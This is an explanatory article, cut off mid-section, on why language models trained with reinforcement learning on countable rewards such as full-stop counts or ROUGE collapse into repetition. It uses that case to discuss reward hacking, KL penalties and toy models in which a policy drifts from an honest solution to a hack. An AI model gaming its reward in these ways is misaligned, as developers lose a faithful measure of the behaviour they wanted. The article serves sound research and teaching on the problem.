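# Degenerate repetition under simple rewards, and what it says about reward hacking in language models

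## What happens when a language model is rewarded for something countable

Degenerate repetition occurs when a language model's output collapses into a few words or symbols, repeated until the text stops making sense. It often appears when researchers use reinforcement learning to train a model on a countable reward, which is a score that a short program can compute from the text, such as its length, the number of full stops or the uses of a given word. Chatbot developers also use learned rewards, which are scores from a second model trained on people's judgements or from a language model acting as judge. Models exploit these too, usually less visibly. In general, reward hacking means scoring well on the reward used in training while failing at what its designers wanted.

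Teachers use the countable case to introduce reward hacking because it is easy to reproduce and notice. It is less clear whether it shows much about learned rewards. That depends on why the repetition happens, and researchers have given several explanations.

### From probabilities to rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. GPT-2, the small OpenAI model from 2019 that appears in the exercise below, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. OpenAI trained it to imitate human text by adjusting its weights until it gave high probability to the tokens that came next in a large body of such text, without scoring any finished piece of writing.

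In reinforcement learning, the language model serves as a policy, a rule for choosing the next token. In the training loop that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates completions to a set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser uses the scores to update the weights. With a countable reward, a few lines of code replace the reward model. The update makes the tokens in high-scoring completions more likely and those in low-scoring completions less likely. Training supplies no examples of good answers. The policy can build only on the completions it samples, so training tends to begin by strengthening habits that the starting model already had.

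The text usually gets a single score when it is finished, so the optimiser has to divide the credit among dozens of tokens. A common solution is to give the model a second output, the value head, which estimates at every position what the finished text will score. Each token gets positive credit if it raises the estimate and negative credit if it lowers it. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also removes the incentive to change a token's probability very much based on a single batch.

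### The reference model and the KL penalty

PPO limits the size of each step, but many small steps can still carry a policy a long way from English. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and subtract from the reward a charge for drifting away from it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the resulting objective as

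$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is a whole text, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $r(x)$ is the reward. The first term is the average reward over texts that the policy generates. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(x)/\pi_0(x))$ over the same texts. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. Because the average is over the policy's own output, the penalty is large when the policy assigns high probability to text that is improbable under the reference model, as Lambert points out.

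The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of drift from the reference model. Suppose that at one position in a text, the reference model gives a full stop a 5% chance, and a full stop earns one point. A policy that always writes a full stop there gains 0.95 points on average over the reference model and drifts from it by $\ln(1/0.05)$, about 3.0 units of KL. With β at 1, the penalty for that drift is 3.0 points, which exceeds the gain, and the best policy raises the chance of a full stop only to about 12.5%. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 points, and the best policy writes a full stop more than 99.9% of the time. With β at zero, there is no penalty, and the best policy always writes a full stop. Real texts are harder to analyze because each token changes the probabilities of the next, but the same tradeoff between reward and drift applies.

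### The full-stop exercise

ARENA, a training course for engineers who want to work on AI safety, has its students build this setup and test it with a reward for full stops. *PPO and RLHF*, from the third-party course companion arena-in-12-weeks, describes the exercise. The student attaches a value head to GPT-2, samples a batch of completions and rewards each one by the number of full stops it contains. PPO then updates the model, with or without a KL penalty against the original GPT-2.

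The companion includes a small calculation showing how a single count at the end affects the credit given to earlier tokens. Three generated tokens have value estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, and the finished text scores 2.0. Each token's credit is the next estimate minus the current one, except for the last token, where it is the actual score minus the current estimate. The credits are therefore 0.3, −0.1 and 1.6. As the value head improves, each full stop should raise the estimate of the final count and so receive credit at its own position.

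arena-in-12-weeks reports that without the penalty, the model drifts into abbreviations such as "U.S.", decimals, and version numbers such as "Python 2.7.12". Its sentences also shrink into fragments, until the result is hardly recognisable as English. With the penalty, the model can raise its count while its text still reads like the original GPT-2's. This description is qualitative, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Students can check the difference with matched runs that share starting weights, prompts, random seed, sampling settings and training budget, so that only the penalty varies.

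If a completion has a fixed number of tokens and the program counts characters, the highest-scoring completion repeats whichever token contains the most full stops. (Some tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary contain several, such as the three-dot ellipsis.) "U.S." and "2.7.12" score well below that maximum, but they are strings in which ordinary English already puts full stops close together, as one would expect from a method that can only strengthen what it samples. The reward favours a page of full stops, and the abbreviations are an intermediate stage. How far a given run gets, and whether it ends up repeating one token or producing a mix of version numbers, depends on more than the reward.

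### Two kinds of repetition

People use "repetition" and "collapse" for two failures that can occur separately. Repetition within a text means that the same words or phrases recur in one output, while sameness across samples means that many outputs are identical or nearly identical. A model that answered every request for a poem with the same polished sonnet would have only the second problem, while one that fell into a different loop each time would have only the first.

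*ReasonXL* gives a practical definition of repetition within a text. *ReasonXL* (2026), a project that trains models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish and French, includes a repetition penalty in its reward, and the penalty looks for these patterns:

- consecutive loops of one to five tokens;
- "token flooding", where one token makes up more than 15% of the text;
- runs of four or more identical characters.

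The program divides the total by the square root of the text's length in tokens and caps the result at 1. A page of full stops triggers all of these checks. A text that repeats "U.S." many times in varied sentences might pass the loop and character checks but still fail the flooding check.

Sameness across samples is usually called mode collapse. Conjecture's *mysteries of mode collapse* describes it as "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns" in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that was much more deterministic than its predecessor. The post first attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. A later correction withdrew that explanation because OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. Sameness alone is therefore weak evidence that a model was trained with reinforcement learning.

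Some papers treat degenerate outputs and mode collapse as separate failures, while others don't distinguish them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists them as separate results of naive reward maximisation, with the KL penalty as the common remedy for both. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories under a judge-based reward, treats recurring word sequences as a sign of reward hacking. Its repetition score was 11.51 for the untrained model, 13.58 after training with an existing method called RaR, and 7.52 with the paper's own method. The paper interprets the low score as a sign that its method preserves "output diversity", but a repetition score alone isn't enough to show that outputs vary from one another. The increase under RaR is a drift in style, far milder than a page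 of punctuation. RaR also left stray non-English tokens in the stories. Lambert lists language switching among the signs of overoptimisation, the point past which a higher score stops meaning better output, along with repeated text, excess special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong.

In the full-stop exercise, a policy that had reached the maximum reward would produce a page of full stops every time. Its output would show both repetition within a text and sameness across samples, so the exercise cannot separate the two failures at that point. What explains one may not explain the other, and some of the disagreement over what causes the collapse comes from authors explaining different failures.

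### Whether a page of full stops is a hack

arena-in-12-weeks presents the full-stop run as a plain case of reward hacking: the model does what the reward measures and not what anyone wanted. There is something odd about the example, though, and the formal definitions bring it out.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Reward hacking, in their account, is what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the functions rank in opposite orders:

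$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average scores under each function. Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each equally worth cleaning. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, it does better by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, and the owner would rank those the other way. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom and leaves out the kitchen, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

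A reward can therefore be hacked only relative to a second reward function. The exercise specifies only one, the count of full stops. A page of full stops gets the highest score, so a policy that produces it has solved the problem as set. It is a hack only when judged by a second function, the readability that people wanted but left out of the reward. The KL penalty partly and indirectly favors readable text by keeping the policy close to GPT-2, whose ordinary output is more or less readable. Adding the penalty changes which policy is optimal, and that policy may no longer produce a page of full stops.

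Adding the second function makes the exercise fit the definition, but this means little because nearly every reward is hackable with respect to nearly every other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy the same way. They say that the definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

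Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a later definition of reward hacking with a stricter requirement for the proxy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, which for a language model would normally be the model before reinforcement learning, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than the base policy's. The correlation requirement excludes proxies that were never sensible, such as the exact opposite of the true reward. Optimising that would lower the true reward, but few people would call it hacking. The full-stop run easily meets the second condition, but it is doubtful that it meets the first. Among ordinary GPT-2 samples, texts with more full stops may read slightly better or slightly worse than texts that ramble on without them, and the reward was chosen for a classroom test, where this didn't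 matter.

Developers fit a learned reward to judgements of text much like the base policy's. If the fitting goes well, the reward correlates with quality on such text, which is why Laidlaw and colleagues count it as a proper proxy. When a policy then raises the score while lowering the quality, that correlation has broken. In the full-stop exercise, the reward may never have correlated with quality at all. This is the main reason for doubting that the exercise is a small model of reward hacking with learned rewards, though the same mechanism could still produce the repetition in both cases.

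There are four main views of that mechanism, and their proponents have mostly been diagnosing particular failures, not arguing with one another. The first is that the specific reward causes the repetition, because a count goes up with every additional unit, so writing the same unit again is the right answer to the problem as stated. The second is that maximising any reward causes it, because even a perfect reward pushes a policy towards its few highest-scoring outputs unless something like a KL penalty limits this. The third is that the repetition begins with the language model's own loops, which occur without any reward because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more likely, and that training then amplifies them. The fourth is that serious reward hacking is a different thing, in which a model acts on beliefs about what its grader rewards, and that we can learn little about it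 from a page of full stops.

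## The view that the reward is to blame

The first view is that the full-stop run collapsed into full stops because the reward favoured them, and that a different reward would have produced different text. Part of this can be checked without running an experiment, because rewards based on counting can have similar descriptions but favour quite different text.

### Which rewards pay for another copy

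Take the word "rain" and four possible rewards: the number of times the word occurs, the share of the text's words that are "rain", whether it occurs at all, and closeness to a target length of eight words (zero at the target, minus one for each word above or below it). Here are the scores for three invented texts:

| Text | Number of uses | Share of words | Present at least once | Closeness to eight words |
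|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rain stopped before we reached the harbour. | 1 | 12.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rain. | 1 | 100% | 1 | −7 |
| Rain rain rain rain rain rain rain rain. | 8 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Of the four, only the number of uses always rewards another copy. The nine-hundredth "rain" adds a point, just as the ninth does.

The share behaves differently. If a text has $k$ uses among $n$ words, one more copy raises the share by

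$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} - \frac{k}{n} = \frac{n-k}{n(n+1)}$$

That is a gain of about 10 percentage points for the ordinary sentence. The other two texts gain nothing because they contain no other words, so a single "Rain." scores the same as a page of it. However, if every completion has the same number of words, the share is the count divided by a constant, and the two rewards rank texts identically. This can happen when the program samples completions of a fixed length.

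Only the first "rain" increases the presence reward. The length reward increases with each word up to the eighth and decreases with each word after that, so it may encourage padding, but it doesn't favor repeating one word over any other padding.

Under both of these rewards, the ordinary sentence scores the same as the eight copies, so something else must make the policy choose the copies. The reward explains the repetition by itself only when it gives copies a higher score.

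### Training on overlap metrics

Between 2015 and 2020, researchers tried many countable rewards on real tasks. They already judged translations, captions and summaries by their overlap with human-written reference texts. BLEU mainly measures precision, the share of the output's short word sequences that also occur in a reference. ROUGE leans towards recall, the share of the reference's sequences that the output contains. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) used both as rewards because it would also report them at test time. Its training method built on REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm related to PPO that works with any score. Other groups soon tried other metrics, and some of their models wrote very odd text.

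Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained a captioning model on SPICE, a metric that parses a caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relations and compares it with a graph built from human captions. SPICE is a borderline case of a countable reward because it needs a parser, but its score is still a count of matches. When shown a fire engine, the model described a double-decker bus "on a street with a bus on the street" and kept adding similar phrases until it hit the 30-word limit. Liu and colleagues blame the metric, which ignores syntax. They then gave equal weight to SPICE and CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption's wording with the human captions, and the model wrote "a red fire truck is on a city street".

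SPICE matched human ratings of captions better than the older metrics did, so it was a sensible proxy, though a full-stop count may not be. Liu and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a metric: it should give high scores to captions that people like, and only to those. SPICE met the first and failed the second, and the failure became obvious only when they optimised for SPICE.

Summaries broke down in another way, which changed with the reward, as the view predicts. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, rewarded a news summariser with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that the summary and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. The model's score on the related ROUGE-1 metric rose from 38.30 to 41.16, while human ratings of its readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. One summary of a motor-racing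 story started normally and ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." When they instead used ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length.

Two details complicate this. At test time the program blocked any three-word sequence from occurring twice in a summary, so longer loops could not have appeared even if training had encouraged them. Paulus and colleagues kept the ROUGE-L reward and raised readability to 7.04 by adding a training term for imitating human summaries. That result fits the second view, that unrestrained maximisation is to blame, at least as well as the first.

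The best evidence for the first view comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *No Metrics Are Perfect*. They trained a model to write five-sentence stories about sets of five photographs, and compared versions that differed in the metric used as the reward:

| Reward | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| BLEU | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
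| METEOR | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| CIDEr | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

METEOR mostly matches single words, and the model trained on it produced sentences like "The and it were to be the." The model trained on ROUGE-L wrote "we the was a . and to the ." over and over. Both outputs consist of words so common that almost any reference story contains them. Training on BLEU or CIDEr did not cause this kind of collapse.

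The ROUGE-L text was less of a loop than it appears. The model wrote the five sentences in parallel, one per photograph, using the same weights and without access to the other four. It gave the same answer for different photographs, which is closer to producing the same output across samples than to repeating itself within a text. BLEU and CIDEr may also have done no damage because they had little effect of any kind. Many sensible stories scored close to zero on both, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the scores were too low to guide training.

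A later result suggests that language models can be trained on BLEU without their text degrading. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU against reference answers to train models to follow general instructions, and on four benchmarks they did about as well as models trained with a learned reward. BLEU counts a word sequence only as many times as it occurs in a reference, so extra copies add no matches and lower the precision. The result fits the view that the reward is to blame, although modern language models also start out as much better writers than the captioning networks of 2018.

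### Stock phrases from novels

A reward can also favour a type of sentence. Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, trained a small network to write sentences like those in a collection of books, without any prompt. One of their rewards was BLEU with all 500,000 training sentences as references, so a run of up to four tokens could earn credit if it occurred in any of them. Direct speech appeared in 40% of the training sentences and in 99% of the trained model's outputs. Typical outputs were "phoenix, he'll kill him" and "apparently he's dead", each with closing quotation marks. One plausible reason is that a stock phrase followed by a full stop and quotation marks is very likely to match part of a reference.

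The model had learned a few templates and was changing the names in them. The individual sentences don't loop, and in a batch of 600, 83% were distinct as whole sentences. But only 19% of the four-token sequences in the batch were distinct, compared with 97% in the training data.

Their other reward used BERT, a language model that represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which depends on the word's context. The reward was higher when the embeddings of the output's tokens were close to embeddings from the training text. Used on its own, this reward also led to a new failure, in which outputs repeated function words and punctuation. Schmidt and Hofmann link this to BERT embedding such tokens differently from other words.

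They then combined the two, weighting the BERT reward at one quarter and BLEU at three quarters, and direct speech still made up 95% of outputs. This doesn't tell us much about the cause, since BLEU was still most of the reward. Besides the reward, Schmidt and Hofmann point to the limits of REINFORCE and to a sharp fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

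### Piling up emotion words

In a more recent case, the scoring formula itself shows where the loophole was. The model in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), by Lian, Zhang and colleagues, watches a video clip and lists the emotions of the person in it, using any words it likes. To score the list, a program reduces each word to its base form, merges synonyms, and assigns the result to a core category on an emotion wheel, a chart that groups finer emotions under basic ones. It then removes duplicates and compares the predicted categories with the true ones. If there are $p$ predicted categories, $t$ true categories and $m$ matches, the score for one answer is

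$$F = \frac{2m}{p+t}$$

averaged over five different wheels.

Suppose that the true categories are happiness and surprise. On a single wheel, "happy" scores 2/3. "Happy, joyful, cheerful, delighted" also scores 2/3, because the four words merge into one category. Adding a word from a new category raises the score to 1 if it is right and lowers it to 1/2 if it is wrong. In general, adding a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than $m/(p+t)$, which is half the current score. In this example, that threshold is 1/3.

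The model did start writing long lists of redundant emotion words. Lian and colleagues call this reward hacking and explain it the same way, saying that synonyms leave the score unchanged while more words give more chances of a match. They then multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the list was longer than the true one. If the model lists six words when there are two true labels, the strictest of their three penalties cuts the reward to a fifth, and the loosest cuts it to about 39%. All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. The benchmark score fell only from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05, although the strictest penalty made the reward deteriorate during training.

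In an earlier version of the work, *AffectGPT-R1* (2026), the same team says it removed the KL penalty because it was holding back performance. The length penalties stopped the padding there too, so changing the reward was enough even without a KL penalty. This is good evidence for the first view, although the padding consisted of lists of near-synonyms, not one word repeated. The length penalties also actively penalized extra words rather than just removing the reward for them.

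### What would count against the view

If the reward is to blame, the repetition should stop when repeating a word no longer raises the reward. The obvious test is to compare two matched runs, one rewarded for the number of times a word appears and the other for whether it appears at all. The first model should fill its output with the word, while the second should use it once and otherwise write much as before. Repetition under the presence reward would be evidence against the view that the reward is to blame, and experiments with such rewards are part of the case for the view discussed next. Readable output under the count reward would be weaker evidence, because a KL penalty or a short training run could also keep the output readable.

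A more extreme test is to use a reward that has nothing to do with the text. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, giving every token a reward of 1 in a simulation based on a translation model. The updates from a constant reward cancel out when averaged over all possible samples. But REINFORCE makes whatever it samples more likely, and it mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so a single update usually raised the probability of the most likely tokens further. Average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85 after one step. The researchers suspected that this sharpening caused part of the gains others had credited to their rewards.

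Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disagreed. When they adapted a translation model to a new kind of text, BLEU rewards improved its score by up to 6.7 points, while a constant reward brought no notable gain, so the reward clearly affected what the model learned. Yet sharpening occurred with both rewards. The average probability of the model's top token rose by 115% under the constant reward and by 89% under plain training on BLEU. On text like the model's original training data, it rose by only 1% under the constant reward, against 25% for BLEU.

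Both papers show that a policy's choices can narrow for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. They measured next-token probabilities, though, and a model can concentrate its probability on fewer tokens without becoming repetitive. The narrowing matters most when the reward scores two outputs equally, as the presence reward does with the sentence about the harbour and eight copies of "rain". If training regularly ended in the eight copies, the cause would have to be the optimisation or the language model itself.

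## The view that maximising any reward is to blame

Korbak and colleagues argue that training purely to raise the average reward collapses a language model, whatever the reward measures. They treat this as a separate problem from misspecification, in which the reward measures the wrong thing. Their argument is about the policy that would score best, so it doesn't depend on the training algorithm or on what the model wrote before training.

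### Why the average reward favours a single text

Suppose a model can write only three texts, which score 10, 9 and 2, and it writes them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. Its average reward is 8.8. If it always wrote the first text, the average would be 10, which no mixture can beat. The text that scores 9 may be nearly as good, but writing it even occasionally keeps the average below 10.

The same reasoning applies to the set of all possible texts. If one text scores highest, the best policy produces it every time. If several tie for the top score, the best policy can split its probability among them in any way, but it gives none to the rest.

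Even with a perfect reward, one that ranked poems exactly as a discerning reader would, the best policy would be to repeat the best poem forever. Korbak and colleagues point out that perfect exploration wouldn't help either, because the best policy would be the same even if training sampled evenly from all possible texts.

Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for wanting only the single best output in some tasks, such as translation, but they give two reasons to keep the alternatives. A model that spreads its probability over several translations shows how uncertain it is, and methods that compare many candidates often find a better translation than the most likely one.

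Strictly, the argument predicts that samples will be alike, but not that any one of them will be repetitive. The best poem under a perfect reward would presumably not be one word repeated. Korbak and colleagues list repetition and loss of fluency among the symptoms of collapse, and one of their examples is the ROUGE-trained summariser described in the previous section. But something else must explain why the favoured text is repetitive.

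### How the KL penalty changes the best policy

With a KL penalty, the best policy no longer puts everything on one text. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give a short proof. For a policy $\pi$, the penalised objective given earlier, written as a sum over texts, is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\left[r(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

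Now define another policy,

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta \log(\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x)) + \beta \log Z$. When we substitute this into the objective, $\pi_0$ cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

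To get $\pi^*$, we multiply the reference model's probability for each text by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Any text that the reference model could write still has some chance of appearing. As β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring texts. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

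The earlier full-stop calculation looked at a single position. Suppose now that a text has 50 positions, that the reference model fills each one independently, and that it uses a certain token 5% of the time. Each use earns one point. Every use then multiplies the text's probability by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the best policy uses the token at each position with probability

$$p = \frac{0.05\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.05\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.95}$$

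| β | Chance of the token at each position | Average uses per text | Texts containing nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.05 | 2.5 | almost none |
| 1 | 0.125 | 6.3 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 14 | almost none |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 44 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 50 | 96% |

The two kinds of repetition appear at different values of β. At 0.2, the token fills almost nine positions in ten, but the texts still differ in which other tokens appear and where. At 0.1, nearly all the texts are identical.

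The result is very different if a text earns one point for using the token at all. The reference model already uses it in 92% of its texts. Those texts all get the same multiplier, so their relative odds don't change, and lowering β only removes the 8% that lack the token. However small β is, the average number of uses rises from 2.5 to at most 2.7.

With a KL penalty, the best policy repeats itself under a count reward but not under a presence reward, as the first view predicts. Without the penalty, a policy can maximise a presence reward with or without repetition.

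### Seventeen yes/no rewards

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, tested rewards of this kind on the smallest GPT-2. Each reward gave a text 1 if it met a condition and 0 if it didn't, and they tested 17 conditions. Nine required a particular word, ranging from "US", with an original frequency of 7 in 1,000, to "amusing", at 6 in 100,000. Four required at least one word from a list about kitchens, fantasy, politics or computers. The other four used trained classifiers to check whether a text was positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait.

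Khalifa and colleagues trained a model for each condition with each of four methods. The table shows what happened when the condition was to include "Vampire":

| Method | Aim of training | Output for "Vampire" |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Maximise the yes/no reward | "Vampire Vampire Vampire", until the text ends |
| REINFORCE with a fluency factor | Maximise the yes/no reward times GPT-2's probability for the text | The same line from a trading card, 10,000 times in 10,000 samples |
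| PPO with a KL penalty | Maximise the yes/no reward minus a charge for drift | Varied sentences, most containing the word |
| Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), the paper's own method | Match GPT-2's own distribution over texts that meet the condition | Varied sentences, most containing the word |

The REINFORCE result would count against blaming the reward. A text earned the full point for one "Vampire" and nothing for further copies, yet the model filled its texts with the word. The same happened with "Paris" and "China". The outputs also resembled one another. One looping text accounted for 1,576 of 10,000 "Vampire" samples, and another for 1,370.

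The version with a fluency factor matches the argument about the average reward most closely. GPT-2 gives different texts different probabilities, so there are almost no ties and one text is best. Several of these models wrote a single text every time. The models for "Canada" and "China" even settled on the same one, a website's menu of countries that includes both. Adding fluency to the reward got rid of the word loops but made the sameness complete. (For "Wikileaks" and "amusing", the displayed samples from this method are ordinary sentences without the word, so training seems never to have found it.)

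The KL penalty prevented the word loops, but it didn't always keep the samples different from one another. When the condition was very positive text, a newspaper notice that included the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" appeared 4,418 times in 10,000 samples, and another newspaper notice appeared 3,560 times. Khalifa and colleagues report that this method lacked diversity across samples in 5 of the 17 experiments.

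The penalty may also have stopped the model from learning to use some rare words. None of the displayed samples for "Wikileaks" contain the word. GPT-2's original frequency for it was about 8 in 100,000, and β started at 0.2. By the formula above, the best policy at that β would use the word in only about 1% of texts. But the program adjusted β during training, and seven of the eight displayed samples for "Vampire", which is about as rare, contain "Vampire". Chance may have played a part, since training can only strengthen a word that turns up in its samples.

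GDC produced the most varied text, but on average its models met their conditions less than 100% of the time. To see why, Khalifa and colleagues sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 to imitate most of them, holding out the rest. The version that best predicted the held-out texts used the word in only 56% of the texts it generated. Versions that used it more often were overfitting, which suggests that it is hard to meet such a condition every time while staying close to GPT-2, even without reinforcement learning.

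Korbak and colleagues also use GDC to argue that KL minimisation explains why penalised training succeeds. They say that maximising reward without minimising KL leads to collapse, but that minimising KL works well even without maximising reward.

The experiments only partly support this. The KL-penalised models avoided word loops, but some still wrote the same text thousands of times. The comparison with GDC is also uneven, because GDC used batches of 2,048 texts and the KL-penalised method used batches of 256. A later section discusses how well such penalties work with learned rewards.

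### Why a word that pays once fills the text

There are several possible reasons why REINFORCE produced "Vampire Vampire Vampire" when one use was enough.

One possible explanation is that extra copies guard against the word not appearing at all. The policy samples its tokens, so giving the word a high probability at many positions makes it more likely to appear at least once. But this benefit soon shrinks. If a text has 40 positions and each has an independent 10% chance of containing the word, the text will include it 98.5% of the time. The single-word texts in the experiment had 25 tokens, so the same 10% chance would include the word 92.8% of the time, and a 20% chance would raise that to 99.6%. This can explain a few copies, but it gives the policy almost no reason to fill the text with the word.

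Another is that REINFORCE gives credit to every token in a successful text. For a text $x$ with reward $R(x)$, the update follows

$$R(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the quantity after it fastest. The logarithm is a sum over the text's tokens, and the same reward multiplies every term. If a successful text happens to contain four copies of "Vampire", all four get credit, although one would have earned the point.

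Some of the other outputs fit this explanation. The model trained to write "Canada" produced long runs of "oil", and the one trained to write "amusing" drifted into "hilarious, hilarious, hilarious". Neither word earned any reward, but training may have reinforced them because they appeared in texts that also contained the rewarded word.

But credit for irrelevant tokens averages out, as does the effect of the constant reward that Choshen and colleagues tested, so it matters only because training uses a limited number of samples. Once every text contains the word, every text earns 1, so basic REINFORCE is training on a constant reward. That can still sharpen the policy, and nothing pulls the policy back towards ordinary English.

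The language model's own tendency to loop, the starting point of the third view, may contribute too. It also keeps the KL penalty for long loops small.

Khalifa and colleagues were comparing training methods. Their results show that a yes/no reward doesn't prevent repetition when there is no KL penalty, but they don't show which of these causes produced it. A follow-up could put the word in the prompt and count it there, so that every text passed from the start. Insurance would then have no value, and any loops that still formed would need another explanation. Subtracting the average reward from each score would test the constant-reward explanation, because updates would stop once every text passed.

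### How a likely text takes over

The KL-penalised objective should not have favoured the newspaper notice so heavily. Under the best policy for a yes/no reward, passing texts keep the relative odds that GPT-2 gave them. The notice could therefore make up 44% of the output only if it made up at least 44% of GPT-2's very positive texts. That is very unlikely, because GDC aims to reproduce exactly those texts, and each of its displayed samples appeared only once in 10,000. The KL-penalised model must have been far from the best policy for its objective.

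A toy model from Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, suggests how this can happen. A policy chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. Each action has an adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the action more likely. On average, training changes the logit of action $i$ in proportion to

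$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the action's probability, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose that actions A and B each earn 1 and C earns 0, and that the policy chooses them 20%, 10% and 70% of the time. The average reward is 0.3, so A and B both beat it by 0.7. But A's logit rises by 0.14 units for every 0.07 that B's rises, simply because the policy chooses A twice as often.

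This increases A's lead, which makes the next difference larger. The log-odds of A against B grow at the rate $(\pi_A - \pi_B)(r - \bar r)$, where $r$ is the reward that A and B share. This rate is positive as long as A is ahead and the policy sometimes chooses C. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. The action that starts out more likely eventually dominates, even though A and B earn the same reward.

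If A and B start out equally likely, chance can determine which one training favours. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point came to favour different actions, depending on which ones they sampled early on. The outcomes varied more with small batches and a high learning rate.

The same process could favour a stock notice. Once GPT-2 has written the first few words, each following word is nearly certain, so it probably writes the whole notice more often than almost any other positive text of that length. Training would then sample and reinforce the notice more often. A KL penalty opposes this, but if the penalty is too weak or training is unstable, the notice could still come to dominate the model's output.

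GDC counteracts the process directly. As Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues explain, the simplest form of this kind of training weights each sampled text by its target probability divided by the policy's current probability for it. If the policy produces a text ten times too often, each copy gets a tenth of the weight it would have at the right frequency. REINFORCE gives every copy the full reward, however often the policy produces it.

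When rewards differ, training can also favour an initially likely action for a while over one that earns more. Geodesic simulated a choice between an honest solution that earned 0.8 on average and a hack that earned 1. If the hack started out rare, the policy learned the honest solution first and moved to the hack only after more training. The abbreviations in the full-stop exercise may be favoured early in training in a similar way.

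Geodesic says that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. A language model chooses among an enormous number of texts, and training on one text also changes the probabilities of others that share its words. The toy models do show that a policy can settle on one of several equally good outputs even when the reward has no flaw.

### A collapse far from the best score

In the cases so far, the collapsed models usually scored well. Mukherjee's *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes one that didn't. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in exactly 20 characters. A summary of that length scored 0, and a summary lost one point for each character over or under. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, trained with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001).

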